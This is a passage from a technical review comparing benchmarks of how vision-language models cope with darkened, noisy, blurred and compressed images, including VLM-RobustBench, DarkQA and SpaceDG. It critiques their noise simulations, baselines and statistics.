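−2.2 · (γ − 1) · log₂(x) stops

At the strongest darkening setting, a mid-grey of 128 loses 4.4 stops and drops to level 32, while a shadow at level 51 loses about 10 stops and drops to 2. The two milder settings do not reduce accuracy on MMBench. Even the strongest, which removes most of the shadow detail, is not among the five most harmful distortions for any of the nine models tested on that benchmark.

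Differences in the questions don't seem to explain the gap. MMBench questions cover many things, including image style, comparisons of attributes and diagrams with text. Picking one of four random dishes should be easier than most of that, so the food models should have lost less accuracy in the dark. Allowing for guessing doesn't explain the gap either. Seeing the picture raises MMBench scores by 46.7 points on average, and the strongest darkening removes at most 9% of that benefit, whereas darkening removed all of the benefit for Qwen2-VL-2B in the first food study. The type of picture may matter more than the questions, because a dimmed diagram still has sharp black lines on a plain background, while the soft textures of a dimmed curry are easier to lose. That could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it, since the gap is more than 50 points.

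The models differ too. Ferdous used older models with about two billion parameters, while the smallest in the benchmark has four billion. In the follow-up, Ferdous found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL still got a fifth of the darkest food pictures wrong. For Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller but newer model, darkening by 7.3 stops turned right answers into wrong ones on only 2.7% of MMBench questions. So size alone doesn't explain the gap. Newer training might explain part of it, but nobody has run the old models on the benchmark's dark pictures.

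The remaining possible explanation is noise. The benchmark darkens a finished picture without adding noise, so even at a factor of 0.1, each channel keeps about 26 clean levels, enough to show most outlines. Ferdous also added noise, and very little noise is enough to harm a dark picture. The benchmark's mildest Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02, does no harm to a bright picture. In a picture dimmed to 15%, the same noise would be 13% of the brightest possible signal, a higher ratio than the benchmark's strongest setting produces at full brightness.

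Missing noise is therefore the best explanation for why darkening does little harm, but the benchmark's results for photon noise complicate it. That noise is severe. If the scale in the table is the number of photons that a white pixel collects, as is usual, the strongest setting leaves a signal-to-noise ratio of √5, or about 2.2, even in the brightest areas. Yet it lowers accuracy by only 5 to 13 points, depending on the family. Neither heavy noise on a bright picture nor darkness without noise makes these models collapse. The food studies combined noise and darkness, but the benchmark never does, so the paired pictures that Park and colleagues made for DarkQA are better suited to settling whether missing noise is the explanation.

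### When stronger damage does less harm

Glass blur, which imitates frosted glass by randomly swapping nearby pixels and smoothing the picture, gives the strangest result in the benchmark. In all four open model families, it reduces accuracy less as its strength rises. The loss shrinks from 10.7 points to 5.5 in Gemma 3, for example, and from about 6.9 to 6.1 in the Allen Institute's Molmo2. Because the pattern appears in all four families, it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

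Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that what looks bad to people differs from what is hard for models. There may be a simpler explanation. The appendix lists only one parameter for glass blur, the width of the smoothing, which grows from 0.5 to 1.3 pixels. If the program moves pixels equally far at every strength, the "low" pictures are just as scrambled as the "high" ones but less smoothed, so the swapped pixels leave jagged speckle along every edge. Stronger smoothing makes neighbouring pixels more alike before the swap and removes much of the speckle afterwards. The result looks blurrier and therefore worse to a person, but the encoder receives something closer to an ordinary out-of-focus photograph.

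The researchers also claim, more broadly, that the visible severity of a distortion is a weak predictor of its difficulty for models. The accuracy loss shrank at least once from one strength to the next in 30% of model and distortion pairs on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. The rank correlation between strength and loss, which would be 1 if loss always rose with strength, averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

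The MMMU-Pro half of this is weak evidence. When a distortion does almost no damage, the order of its three losses is close to random, and a random order would break the expected sequence five times out of six. On MMMU-Pro, the loss is a point or less, which is at most five questions, in 61% of the graded combinations of model and setting. At low strength the average loss is 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points for a single model, estimated from the number of answers that changed. The researchers argue that the violations reflect true model behaviour because their program produces the same distorted pictures every time. This rules out randomness in the distortions, but a different fifth of the questions would still give a different order.

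The severity labels also make it hard to compare kinds of damage. "Low" glass blur does more harm than "high" JPEG compression, but these labels refer to program settings that the researchers chose, not ratings by human viewers. If they had set "high" at quality 5 instead of 20, JPEG would look more harmful. The benchmark does show that a developer cannot judge the risk from the label or from whether a picture still looks fine at a glance.

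### Patches and displaced detail

Saxena and colleagues suspect that the image encoder's use of patches explains why darkening does less harm than scrambling pixels. Dimming a patch leaves its edges where they were, so the encoder can still recognise the pattern. Bending, scrambling or resampling changes the pattern itself, so the encoder has to interpret patches unlike those in its training.

The ranking of distortions fits this idea. At high strength, the most harmful on MMBench are upsampling and elastic transform. Elastic transform warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber, and it lowers scores by 23 to 29 points. The researchers class nine of the 49 distortions as spatial or resampling. These account for about two-thirds of the losses above ten points on MMBench and all nine such losses on MMMU-Pro.

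Other results fit less well. Inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative, moves no edges but lowers MMBench scores by 10.1 points. Solarizing, which inverts only the pixels above a brightness threshold, lowers InternVL3.5's score by up to 12.9 points. Rotating the picture by 30 degrees moves nearly everything, yet it is not among the five worst distortions for any model on MMBench. The tone results would better fit a narrower rule, that models cope with changes of tone as long as lighter areas stay lighter than darker ones. Dimming preserves this order, as does automatic contrast adjustment, which causes no loss, while inversion and solarizing do not.

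Turning pictures upside down lowers accuracy by 10.3 points and mirroring them lowers it by 6.9, but these figures are hard to use as evidence. Mirroring a picture reverses any writing in it and changes the right answer to any question about left and right, while the answer key stays the same. Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct for the flipped picture.

Upsampling is the most damaging distortion, which is puzzling because enlarging a picture discards nothing. Gemma 3 resizes its input to 896×896 pixels anyway, so an enlarged picture should reach its encoder looking much like the original, yet it loses 32 points, about as much as the others. One possible explanation is that the program enlarges the picture and then crops it to the original size. A sixfold enlargement would then leave only one thirty-sixth of the scene. That could explain why models lose an average of two-thirds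 of the benefit of having a picture in this setting, and the loss would have little to do with patches. Until someone checks the released code, the 34-point figure is poor evidence about how models handle resized photographs. Downsampling is closer to what apps do to pictures, and reducing them to 15% of their size lowers the four families' scores by between 5 and 10 points.

If the hypothesis is right, models whose encoders do not use patches should be less affected by displaced detail, but the benchmark has no such models to compare. It also measures only final answers, which cannot show whether the encoder lost the information or the language model failed to use it.

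### How the no-image baseline changes the exam results

The distortions lower scores by fewer points on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, but several of them remove a larger share of the benefit models get from seeing the picture. The worst loss for any direct-answering model is 13.9 points on MMMU-Pro and 33.9 on MMBench. However, having the picture raises MMMU-Pro scores by only 11.9 points on average. The mildest glass blur lowers scores by 5.5 points on MMMU-Pro, about 45% of the benefit, and by 8.1 points on MMBench, about 17%. The strongest zoom blur, which smears a picture outward from its centre, removes 78% of the benefit on MMMU-Pro and 25% on MMBench.

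Motion blur also looks more serious by this measure. The strongest setting lowers InternVL3.5-4B's score on MMMU-Pro by 5.9 points, about half of what the average model gains from seeing the picture. This would make sense, because exam questions often depend on small labels and thin lines in a diagram, which are among the first details blur destroys. However, the figure rests on about 31 questions.

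Small losses on MMMU-Pro can also mean that a model was getting little from the image even before it was distorted. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 35.2% when it answers directly and never loses more than 9 points. The "thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scores 50.0% but loses 23.1 points under the strongest upsampling, probably because it gets more from the clean image. A developer who turns on reasoning to raise accuracy should repeat the robustness tests, because results from the direct mode may be far too optimistic.

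The clean score can also mislead, because the researchers subtract all 133 results from it, and a lucky clean run makes every distortion look harmful. This seems to have happened with Gemma-3-12B. On MMMU-Pro, 97% of the settings do not improve its accuracy, and even a dimming of about one stop, which few people would notice in a snapshot, appears to lower its accuracy by 3.7 points. That is not enough to conclude that Gemma is sensitive to light.

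### Captions that suffer from blur and compression

Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, reach a very different conclusion about compression and motion blur, which they say "dramatically degrade performance across models". They tested how well eight models, including BLIP, LLaVA, SmolVLM and PaliGemma, write captions. They made the distorted images from 1,000 photographs in Flickr30k, a collection of everyday scenes with five human-written captions each.

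An obvious suspect is the scoring. Measures such as BLEU and CIDEr count the words and phrases that a model's caption shares with the human ones, so "a puppy runs over a lawn" scores badly against "a dog is playing on grass". The researchers therefore added a measure of meaning. A separate network turns both captions into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Here is what the strongest motion blur did to the captions of SmolVLM2, a small model from Hugging Face:

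| Measure | Clean | Strongest motion blur | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (single words) | 0.485 | 0.331 | −32% |
| CIDEr (rarer phrases) | 0.230 | 0.030 | −87% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.657 | 0.362 | −45% |

CIDEr exaggerates the damage, but similarity of meaning falls by almost half, so word overlap cannot be the whole story.

The blur settings don't explain it either, because Velayuthan and Tavakkoli describe blurs of 5 to 15 pixels, the same range as in VLM-RobustBench. The age of the models may matter, since BLIP dates from 2022, but SmolVLM, the predecessor of SmolVLM2, lost only 3 points to a blur of about 15 pixels in the first food study. The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. To write a caption, a model has to name the people, the objects and the action without any hints, whereas in a multiple-choice question it only has to recognise the right answer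 among the options. If blur turns a guitar into a brown smudge, a model can fail to name it in a caption but still pick "guitar" as the most plausible of four options.

Even so, the size of the effect is doubtful. The results table gives only one model for each noise and strength, and the model changes from row to row, so the table cannot show how one model declines as blur increases. All 24 damaged conditions, including the ones labelled "low", score below the worst model's score on clean pictures. PaliGemma's similarity score falls by 31% under the mildest motion blur, which is a lot for a streak of about 5 pixels. Some difference between the clean and damaged runs, such as another prompt or another way of resizing, could have lowered all the damaged scores. There is also no score for captions written without a picture, so it is unclear how close 0.362 is to that baseline.

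The evidence that JPEG compression does harm is even weaker. The text reports a low of 0.228 under strong compression, but the results table has no JPEG rows and the paper doesn't give the quality setting. If the setting was near the bottom of the scale, the result could be consistent with the tiny losses at quality 20. The paper also lists lighting changes among its distortions but reports no results for them, so it doesn't help explain why darkness sharply lowers accuracy on some tests and barely affects it on others.

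## Dark rooms simulated with sensor noise

Noise explains only part of the disagreement between the tests of darkness. For DarkQA, Park and colleagues made two dark versions of each picture, one without noise and one with simulated sensor noise. At 7.5 stops, about the darkest setting of VLM-RobustBench, the accuracy of six open models fell by an average of 10 points without noise and 21 points with it. But even the drop without noise was more than twice the drop that Saxena and colleagues found at nearly the same darkness, so the two tests must also differ in some other way.

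Park and colleagues built the benchmark for household robots, which have to work at night and during power cuts. They first posted it in December 2025 as DarkEQA. *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* has since accepted the paper, according to *One paper has been accepted!* (2026), a notice from KAIST, the Korean university where two of the four researchers work. The accuracies below come from the first version. The error analysis, the check against real photographs and the comparison with people come from the revision.

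### Questions about 52 indoor scenes

The pictures show 52 scenes from HM3D-Sem, a collection of 3D scans of building interiors with labelled objects. A person steered a virtual camera through each scene, and the researchers kept a frame every couple of seconds. The resulting dataset has 3,911 frames of 2560×1440 pixels and about 9,400 questions. The questions cover whether an object is in the picture ("Is there a cushion in the image?"), what colour it is, which object is closest to the camera, what kind of room the picture shows, and whether the room suits a purpose such as sleeping.

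A program generates the questions and answers from the labels and distances in the scans. It classifies rooms by their contents, so a room with a bed is a bedroom and a room with a toilet is a bathroom. It generates a question about the closest object only if the picture contains at least two suitable objects and the nearest is clearly nearer than the next. No language model is used, which keeps model errors out of the answer key and makes the questions reproducible.

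Each question is about a single frame, so poor navigation or a faulty memory of earlier rooms can't cause a wrong answer. Even in good light, the models get only 67–76% right, so about a quarter of the questions are hard, or ambiguous in a way that the program's rules don't catch.

### Turning a finished picture into noisy raw data

The noise-free version uses the three-step darkening described earlier. The noisy version takes more work, because the physics of noise applies to the sensor's raw data and not to finished pictures. The program does the following:

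1. It reverses the camera's processing. It undoes the tone curve and the gamma encoding, converts the colours back to the camera's own, removes the white balance and keeps only one colour value per pixel, as a sensor would.
2. It adds four kinds of noise to these raw values.
3. It restores the white balance, fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels and converts the colours again.
4. It darkens the result by 2, 4, 6, 7.5 or 9 stops.
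5. It applies gamma encoding and rounds to 8 bits.

The noise in step 2 follows a model from Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021), *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, who developed it to train software that cleans up very dark photographs. It gives the raw value D of a pixel as

D = K · (I + N_photon) + N_read + N_row + N_rounding

Here I is the average number of electrons that light frees in the pixel, and K is the gain, the number of digital units per electron. N_photon is the random variation in photon arrivals, which photographers call shot noise.

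Read noise comes from the camera's electronics. Many simulations draw it from a bell curve, but Wei and colleagues found that real sensors produce extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts. A distribution with heavier tails fitted their measurements much better in one comparison (R² of 0.972 against 0.886, where 1 is a perfect fit). They also found that the read noise does not average to zero, and that its average differs between red, green and blue. These offsets are unnoticeable in good light, but if the camera amplifies the signal a hundredfold, it amplifies them too, and the picture takes on a colour cast.

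Row noise shifts every pixel in a row by the same random amount, which produces faint horizontal stripes. Rounding noise, also called quantization noise, occurs when the camera rounds a voltage to a whole number.

The gain is easy to measure. Photon counts have a variance equal to their mean, so for an evenly lit surface

variance of D = K · (average signal) + variance of the electronic noise

To find K, Wei and colleagues photographed a sheet of white paper, plotted variance against signal and took the slope. They measured the electronic noise from photographs taken in a dark room with the lens cap on.

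Park and colleagues draw K at random between 0.1 and 6. To simulate photon noise, they divide the light by a random factor between 100 and 300, add the noise and scale the result back to its original brightness. The noise therefore varies widely between pictures. On the 14-bit scale of many cameras, a white pixel would have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 40 for the most favourable draw, about 10 for a middling one and about 3 for the least favourable.

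Park and colleagues' simulation may apply its steps in the wrong order. The original recipe adds all four kinds of noise while the picture is dim, then brightens it, which multiplies all the noise by 100 to 300. Park and colleagues describe brightening the picture as part of the photon step and adding the other three kinds afterwards. If the code follows that description, read noise, stripes and colour casts are far weaker than in a real photograph of a nearly dark room.

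The revised paper compares the simulation with real photographs, taken in pairs of the same scene in good and poor light. The simulated noise had a divergence of 3.3 from the real noise, compared with 14.8 for plain darkening. Divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and 0 means they are identical. This is good evidence that the simulation is closer to real camera output than plain darkening is, although plain darkening is a weak baseline because it adds no noise. The comparison covers only the statistics of the noise, and does not test whether models lose as much accuracy on real dark photographs as on simulated ones.

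Light in a real dark room is also uneven. A streetlamp may light one wall and leave the bed in shadow, whereas the simulation darkens the whole image by the same number of stops.

### Noise that does not grow with the darkness

The settings Park and colleagues give don't make darker pictures noisier, although their term "level-dependent" noise suggests it. They draw the gain and the light factor from the same ranges at every level, and they darken the picture after adding the noise, which shrinks the noise and the signal together. Apart from the final rounding, the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same from 2 stops of darkening to 9.

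With a real camera, less light means relatively more noise. The table compares the simulated photon noise with the noise a camera would record if it received that much less light. For a loss of E stops, the ratio is √(r / 2^E), where the light factor r is between 100 and 300.

| Stops lost | Light left | Simulated photon noise, relative to a real exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 5 to 8.7 times as strong |
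| 4 | 1/16 | 2.5 to 4.3 times |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1.3 to 2.2 times |
| 7.5 | 1/181 | 0.7 to 1.3 times |
| 9 | 1/512 | 0.4 to 0.8 times |

Only the 7.5-stop pictures have about the right amount of photon noise for their darkness. The 2-stop pictures are far too noisy, like a photograph taken in a nearly dark room at very high gain, brightened to normal and then dimmed slightly. The 9-stop pictures are too clean.

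The accuracy curve for noisy pictures therefore does not predict how accuracy changes as a room gets darker. It starts too low because even the mildest level has heavy noise, and its fall shows the effect of darkening pictures that are already noisy. With realistic noise, the curve would probably stay flat for longer and then drop more steeply.

### What darkening and noise each cost

Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, first without noise and then with it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the only commercial one in the first version, has results only with noise.

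| Model | Original | 2 stops | 4 stops | 6 stops | 7.5 stops | 9 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.6 | 65.2 / 57.4 | 63.3 / 56.9 | 59.5 / 52.6 | 55.2 / 46.9 | 47.1 / 39.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 75.7 | 75.9 / 70.3 | 75.3 / 69.0 | 73.1 / 65.0 | 67.7 / 56.6 | 52.2 / 41.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.1 | 73.9 / 68.5 | 74.0 / 67.1 | 71.8 / 61.7 | 66.8 / 55.3 | 55.6 / 42.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.9 | 74.0 / 68.5 | 73.1 / 66.4 | 69.3 / 59.5 | 62.9 / 50.5 | 45.9 / 31.5 |
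| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.8 | 72.3 / 66.4 | 71.9 / 65.3 | 68.5 / 57.4 | 58.3 / 46.1 | 36.8 / 31.8 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 74.8 | 75.0 / 69.0 | 74.3 / 68.0 | 72.0 / 63.3 | 65.5 / 55.4 | 49.2 / 37.7 |
| Average of these six | 73.0 | 72.7 / 66.7 | 72.0 / 65.4 | 69.0 / 59.9 | 62.7 / 51.8 | 47.8 / 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | – / 70.8 | – / 70.5 | – / 66.9 | – / 64.4 | – / 59.3 |

Plain darkening barely lowers accuracy up to 4 stops, but the loss reaches 4 points at 6 stops, 10 at 7.5 and 25 at 9. Most of the loss at 9 stops occurs because the models fail to use information that survives rounding but is too dark for them. Brightening the noise-free 9-stop pictures with enhancement software cuts the average loss from 25 points to 4. With noise, the same software still leaves a loss of 11 points.

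The accuracy gap between the noisy and noise-free versions of the pictures is 6 points at 2 stops, 7 at 4, 9 at 6 and 11 at 7.5. If the relative noise is the same throughout, this growth must come from the combination of noise and darkness. One plausible reason is that a model can tell an edge from grain when the edge spans fifty brightness levels, but not when it spans three. At 9 stops the gap narrows slightly, to 10 points, partly because some models, such as InternVL3.5-8B, are already close to guessing on the noise-free pictures.

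Some of the gap may come from the simulated raw processing rather than the noise, because only the noisy pictures go through it. That processing discards two of the three colour values at each pixel and then interpolates them, which softens fine detail. It also undoes a tone curve at the start and, in the steps the paper lists, never reapplies it, which changes the contrast.

The loss at 2 stops looks large for noise alone. In VLM-RobustBench, photon noise that left white pixels with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5 lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by only 0.6 points, while the 2-stop pictures here lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 5.6 points despite a typical ratio of about 10. The questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. A third version of each picture, with the raw processing but no noise, would show how much of the gap the noise causes.

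Darkening alone does more harm in DarkQA than in VLM-RobustBench. The gap seems more likely to come from the pictures and questions than from the models, because both tests include Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. MMBench includes diagrams, which stay easy to read when dimmed, whereas DarkQA's rooms are full of cupboards, walls and beds in similar tones. DarkQA also asks about colour, and darkening changes how every colour looks.

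Adding noise brings DarkQA's results closer to those of the food studies, but a large gap remains. At 6 stops with noise, the six models lose 13 points, about a third of their margin over chance. In the first food study, Qwen2-VL-2B lost its entire margin at a similar darkness. The model's age and small size may partly explain the difference, as may the noise that Ferdous added, whose strength is unknown.

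Larger models are not reliably more accurate in this test. Ferdous found that a bigger Qwen2-VL did much better on dark food pictures, but here the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scores 11 points below the 8-billion one on the darkest noisy pictures. The larger InternVL3.5 beats the smaller one by 6 points. With about 9,400 questions, sampling error would be around half a point if the questions were independent. Many come from neighbouring frames of the same 52 scenes, so they aren't fully independent, but that could hardly account for an 11-point difference.

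GPT-4o matches the best open models on clean pictures, but leads the next best model by 16 points on the darkest noisy ones. Neither version of the paper explains why, and OpenAI has not published enough about how the model processes images for anyone else to work out the reason.

### Scores at or below guessing

Two models score under 32% on the darkest noisy pictures, which is below the chance level of 33.35%. That level is an average over the whole set, in which a random guess has a 50% chance of being right on yes-or-no questions and a 20% chance on questions with five options. For example, a set with four yes-or-no questions for every five questions with five options would have a chance level of (4 × 50 + 5 × 20) / 9 = 33.3%.

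At 9 stops, the six open models lose 64% of their margin over chance without noise and 90% with it. GPT-4o loses 37% with noise. The models probably lose an even larger share of the accuracy they gain from seeing the image, since their accuracy without it is usually above chance.

On the darkest pictures, some models also score below GPT-4 given only the text of the questions. GPT-4 may be better at guessing than the small language models inside these VLMs because it has a better idea of what homes usually contain. But this cannot explain a score below random guessing, which happens when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answers.

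A dark picture can cause this because the model uses it as evidence. A text-only model has to guess the colour of a bathtub, and "white" is a good guess. A nearly black picture of the same bathtub can lead a VLM to a different answer. The results by question type support this explanation. The VLMs fall below text-only GPT-4 on colour questions at 7.5 and 9 stops, and on room-type questions at 9 stops. In most other categories, accuracy declines steadily without a comparable failure.

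### "No", "black" and "living room"

The revised paper reports that, at the darkest level, a LLaVA-OneVision model misses objects that are present 89.36% of the time and wrongly reports absent objects 4.96% of the time. On a set with equal numbers of present and absent objects, it would answer "no" to 92% of the questions and get 53% right, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

The model still gets some information from the images, but seldom enough to overcome its tendency to answer "no". It answers "yes" for 10.6% of the objects that are present and 5.0% of those that are absent, so a "yes" is about twice as likely when the object is present.

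For a robot, a tendency to answer "no" in the dark is worse than random errors. If someone asks whether the medicine box is on the table, a model that cannot make out the table will usually answer "no", and the person will look elsewhere even if the box is there. Accuracy alone does not reveal this problem, because a correct "no" counts the same whether the model could make out an empty table or nothing at all.

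The model answers "black" to 87.7% of the colour questions. This is mostly accurate as a description of the pixels, because after a loss of 9 stops even pure white has a value of 15 out of 255, which anyone would call black on its own. But the questions are about the objects, and a person who walks into a dim room doesn't think the furniture has changed colour.

The loss of colour only superficially resembles human night vision, to which Park and colleagues compare it. In the dark, the eye's colour-distinguishing cells receive too little light to respond, but a noise-free dark picture keeps much of its colour. A brown surface with red, green and blue values of 120, 80 and 50 becomes 7, 5 and 3 after 9 stops, and multiplying these by 17 gives 119, 85 and 51. A model that corrected for the overall darkness could still answer "brown". Noise makes this harder because it affects each colour channel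 separately.

For room type, the model answers "living room" 67% of the time. It seems to use this as a default when it can't make out objects that would identify another room, such as a bed, a toilet or a shower. Together, the three habits explain how a model's accuracy can fall to chance or below without the model guessing at random. They also suggest a simple warning sign for a robot's developers, who could log the answers and look for a sudden run of "no" and "black".

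### The same dark pictures shown to people

The revision also includes an open-ended test, in which GPT-4o and human participants answered without a list of options. At 7.5 stops, GPT-4o's score fell by 8.3 points and the human score by 34.4. GPT-4o lost a similar 10.4 points on the multiple-choice questions at the same level, so those questions did not greatly understate its loss. In the captioning results, by contrast, the models seemed to degrade badly without options to choose from.

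This does not prove that GPT-4o sees better in the dark than people do, because people saw the pictures as light from a display, while the model received pixel values. At 7.5 stops, white has a pixel value of 24 and a mid-grey has 12. A standard screen shows a value of 24 at 1/181 of its full brightness. On a monitor that reaches 300 candelas per square metre, a common figure for office screens, white would give off about 1.7 and the mid-grey about 0.4. Many LCD screens leak around 0.3 where the picture is black, and reflections from a lit room add more, so a grey door almost disappears.

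These problems don't affect the model, which receives the exact values 24 and 12 whatever the lighting in the room. Because displays show dark detail poorly, Park and colleagues amplified sections of the dark pictures in their example figure by up to 50 times so that readers could make anything out.

A person in a real dark room also has advantages that the test removes. Human eyes adapt over many minutes, and a person can step closer or wait for light from a passing car. Even at a desk, the participants could probably have recovered much of their loss by brightening the picture, which without noise still has 25 levels per colour channel. Letting people adjust the brightness would better test whether the models interpret the remaining evidence well.

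As it stands, the human result mainly shows that looking at a picture on a screen is a poor way to judge whether a model can use it. The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Brightened versions of the darkest noisy pictures look readable to people, but the models still get many more questions wrong with them than with the well-lit originals.

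## Spatial questions under nine degradations

Unlike DarkQA, *SpaceDG* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) includes blurred and compressed pictures as well as dark ones, to which it adds sensor noise. It tested 25 models, and low light did the most harm of the three kinds of damage. On average, low light lowered the six commercial models' scores by more than three times as many points as JPEG compression did, with motion blur in between. The test uses only one narrow range of strengths for each kind of damage, so this order may partly reflect the strengths chosen.

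### Answers that come from geometry

The benchmark, SpaceDG-Bench, has 1,102 questions about indoor scenes from ScanNet++, a collection of detailed 3D scans. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the scenes with Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a room as a huge number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. A program can then render the room from any camera position and calculate the distance to every visible surface.

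There are 11 types of question. Some are about the camera, such as which direction it moved between two views of a room, and how far. Others are about objects, such as whether the picture shows a particular lamp, how many jackets are visible, or which of two things is taller. A third group is about both, for example where a door is relative to the camera.

A program calculates the answers from the recorded camera positions and the objects' positions in the scan, so blurring or darkening a picture cannot change the correct answer. VLM-RobustBench includes mirrored pictures, and mirroring can change the correct answer. A VLM filtered out descriptions that could fit more than one object, and people then checked the questions.

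Every question comes in a version with clean pictures and in nine degraded versions: defocus, lens distortion, haze, JPEG compression, low light, low resolution, motion blur, overexposure and water droplets on the lens. With 1,102 questions per version, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

### Eighty camera positions and eight lost stops

To create motion blur, the program moves the virtual camera along a short path, renders the scene from 80 positions and averages the results in linear light:

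blurred picture = (1/80) · Σ (view from position i), summed over the 80 positions

This blur is closer to real camera blur than the blur in the food studies, which smeared everything equally. When a camera moves sideways, a nearby chair smears more than the wall behind it, and the 3D scene reproduces this difference.

The motion blur is strong. The camera moves 0.2 to 0.35 and turns 0.06 to 0.12, presumably in metres and radians. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover that distance in a seventh to a quarter of a second. The turn would be 3.4 to 6.9 degrees, which in a photograph spanning 65 degrees leaves a streak 5–11% of the picture's width, compared with about 3% for the strongest blur in the food studies.

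For low light, the program reduces the linear light I by an exposure factor e and then adds noise:

dark picture = k · Poisson(e · I / k) + read noise

Here k is the gain, and Poisson(m) is a random whole number with an average of m, which imitates the random arrival of photons. The factor e is between 0.003 and 0.005, a loss of 7.6 to 8.4 stops of light. After gamma encoding, pure white becomes about 18 to 23 out of 255.

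The noise is added after the image is darkened, so it grows relative to the signal as the light falls, unlike the noise in DarkQA. The published parameters omit the gain and the amount of read noise, so another researcher could use them to reproduce the darkening but not the noise.

JPEG compression uses quality 2 to 5 on the 100-point scale, well below the quality of 20 that VLM-RobustBench calls "high" severity. At these settings, the encoder throws away most fine detail and leaves visible square blocks.

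### Half of the picture's benefit lost in the dark

The table gives the losses in percentage points, and for GPT-5.4 the share of image benefit lost.

| | JPEG | Motion blur | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, six commercial models | 3.7 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy (49.1% on clean pictures) | 44.8% | 40.1% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, loss | 4.3 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4, share of image benefit lost | 14% | 27% | 51% |

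OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 35.1% without any picture. Near-worst JPEG compression removes a seventh of the accuracy that the pictures add, and motion blur removes about a quarter. Low light, which darkens white to about 20 out of 255, removes half.

The Qwen3-VL-8B figures come from an appendix table whose column headings seem to be in the wrong order for that row. As printed, low light lowers the model's accuracy by only 7.8 points and overexposure by 9.0, which conflicts with the researchers' finding that low light is among the most harmful degradations and overexposure among the mildest. The printed headings also give the model about 40% accuracy under either overexposure or motion blur alone, yet it scored 44.7% in a test that combined the two. Both conflicts disappear if the row's nine numbers follow the alphabetical order of the paper's other tables, and the figures above assume that they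 do. The JPEG and motion blur figures differ by less than a point between the two orders.

Zhou and colleagues combined low light, motion blur and low resolution in a condition called night capture, with one at the benchmark's usual strength and the others milder. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 31.5%, below GPT-5.4's score without pictures. Qwen's own score without pictures may be lower than GPT-5.4's, so it may still have got some information from the degraded pictures, but it can't have been much.

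Averaged over all nine degradations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 56.7%, GPT-5.4 46.2%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 44.2% and Qwen3-VL-8B 42.1%. An 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on spatial questions, SenseNova-SI-InternVL3-8B, reaches 53.3%. A high score on damaged pictures can therefore come from skill at the task as much as from tolerance of damage. Models with such training did also lose less, 5.5 points on average compared with 7.6 for general-purpose models. (Fine-tuning on the SpaceDG pictures themselves raises scores much further.)

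### People lose more points from a higher start

Human participants answered a subset of 900 questions, 100 for each degradation. One group saw clean images and scored 80.4%, far above every model. Another group saw degraded images and scored 59.5%. The 20.9-point gap is more than twice the average drop for the general-purpose models, though some of it may come from differences between the two groups.

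People started with higher accuracy, so they had more to lose. Nobody measured how well people guess without the pictures, but GPT-5.4's score of 35.1% without them can serve as a rough stand-in. On that assumption, people lost 46% of the benefit of the pictures, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which fell from 49.1% to 42.1%, lost 50%. People lost more percentage points than this small open model, but a similar share of the benefit.

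On the same 900 degraded questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.9%, less than five points below the people. This does not mean that it sees nearly as well as people in bad conditions, because some questions require estimates of distance and size in metres, which people found hard even with clean pictures. On those pictures, they got 90.2% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 61.2% of those that needed a number and 48.1% of those that needed a list of dimensions. The dark pictures also put people at a disadvantage if they viewed them on ordinary screens, as in DarkQA.

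### Counting suffers more than judging camera movement

Degradation lowers accuracy most on questions about whether an object is present or how many there are, and least on questions about how far or in which direction the camera moved. Zhou and colleagues conclude that degradation mainly harms the perception of fine detail and leaves some geometric judgements intact.

The size of the visual cues is a plausible explanation for the difference. When a camera moves right, door frames and table edges shift left across the whole picture, and these large shapes remain visible under considerable blur. Counting jackets on a chair depends on seeing the edges between dark fabrics, which blur and darkness both erase.

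The statistic behind the ranking is less direct than a drop in accuracy, however. For each kind of question, the researchers pooled all models' clean and degraded scores and calculated the correlation between the score and the condition. With equal numbers of clean and degraded scores, its size is

|r| = d / √(d² + 2(s₁² + s₂²))

where d is the average loss and s₁ and s₂ are the spreads of the models' scores on clean and degraded pictures. The correlation therefore depends on how much the models differ from one another as well as on how much they lose. Suppose that two kinds of question both lose 8 points. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, |r| is 0.71. With a standard deviation of 12 points it is 0.32, although the damage did exactly as much harm.

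A low correlation, like the small losses on MMMU-Pro, can also mean that the models gained little from the clean images. Calculating the share of image benefit lost for each kind of question would show whether camera questions are robust or just too hard for the models.

The same statistic is the basis for the claim that low light and haze are the worst of the nine degradations and that overexposure and distortion are the mildest. The large drops in accuracy under low light are independent evidence that it is among the worst.

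### Answers about things too dark to make out

To find out how damage leads to wrong answers, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, write out its reasoning. They sorted its errors into four types:

- The model misidentifies the damage, for example by taking haze for overexposure, and reasons from there.
- It misjudges directions or relative positions because the cues are distorted.
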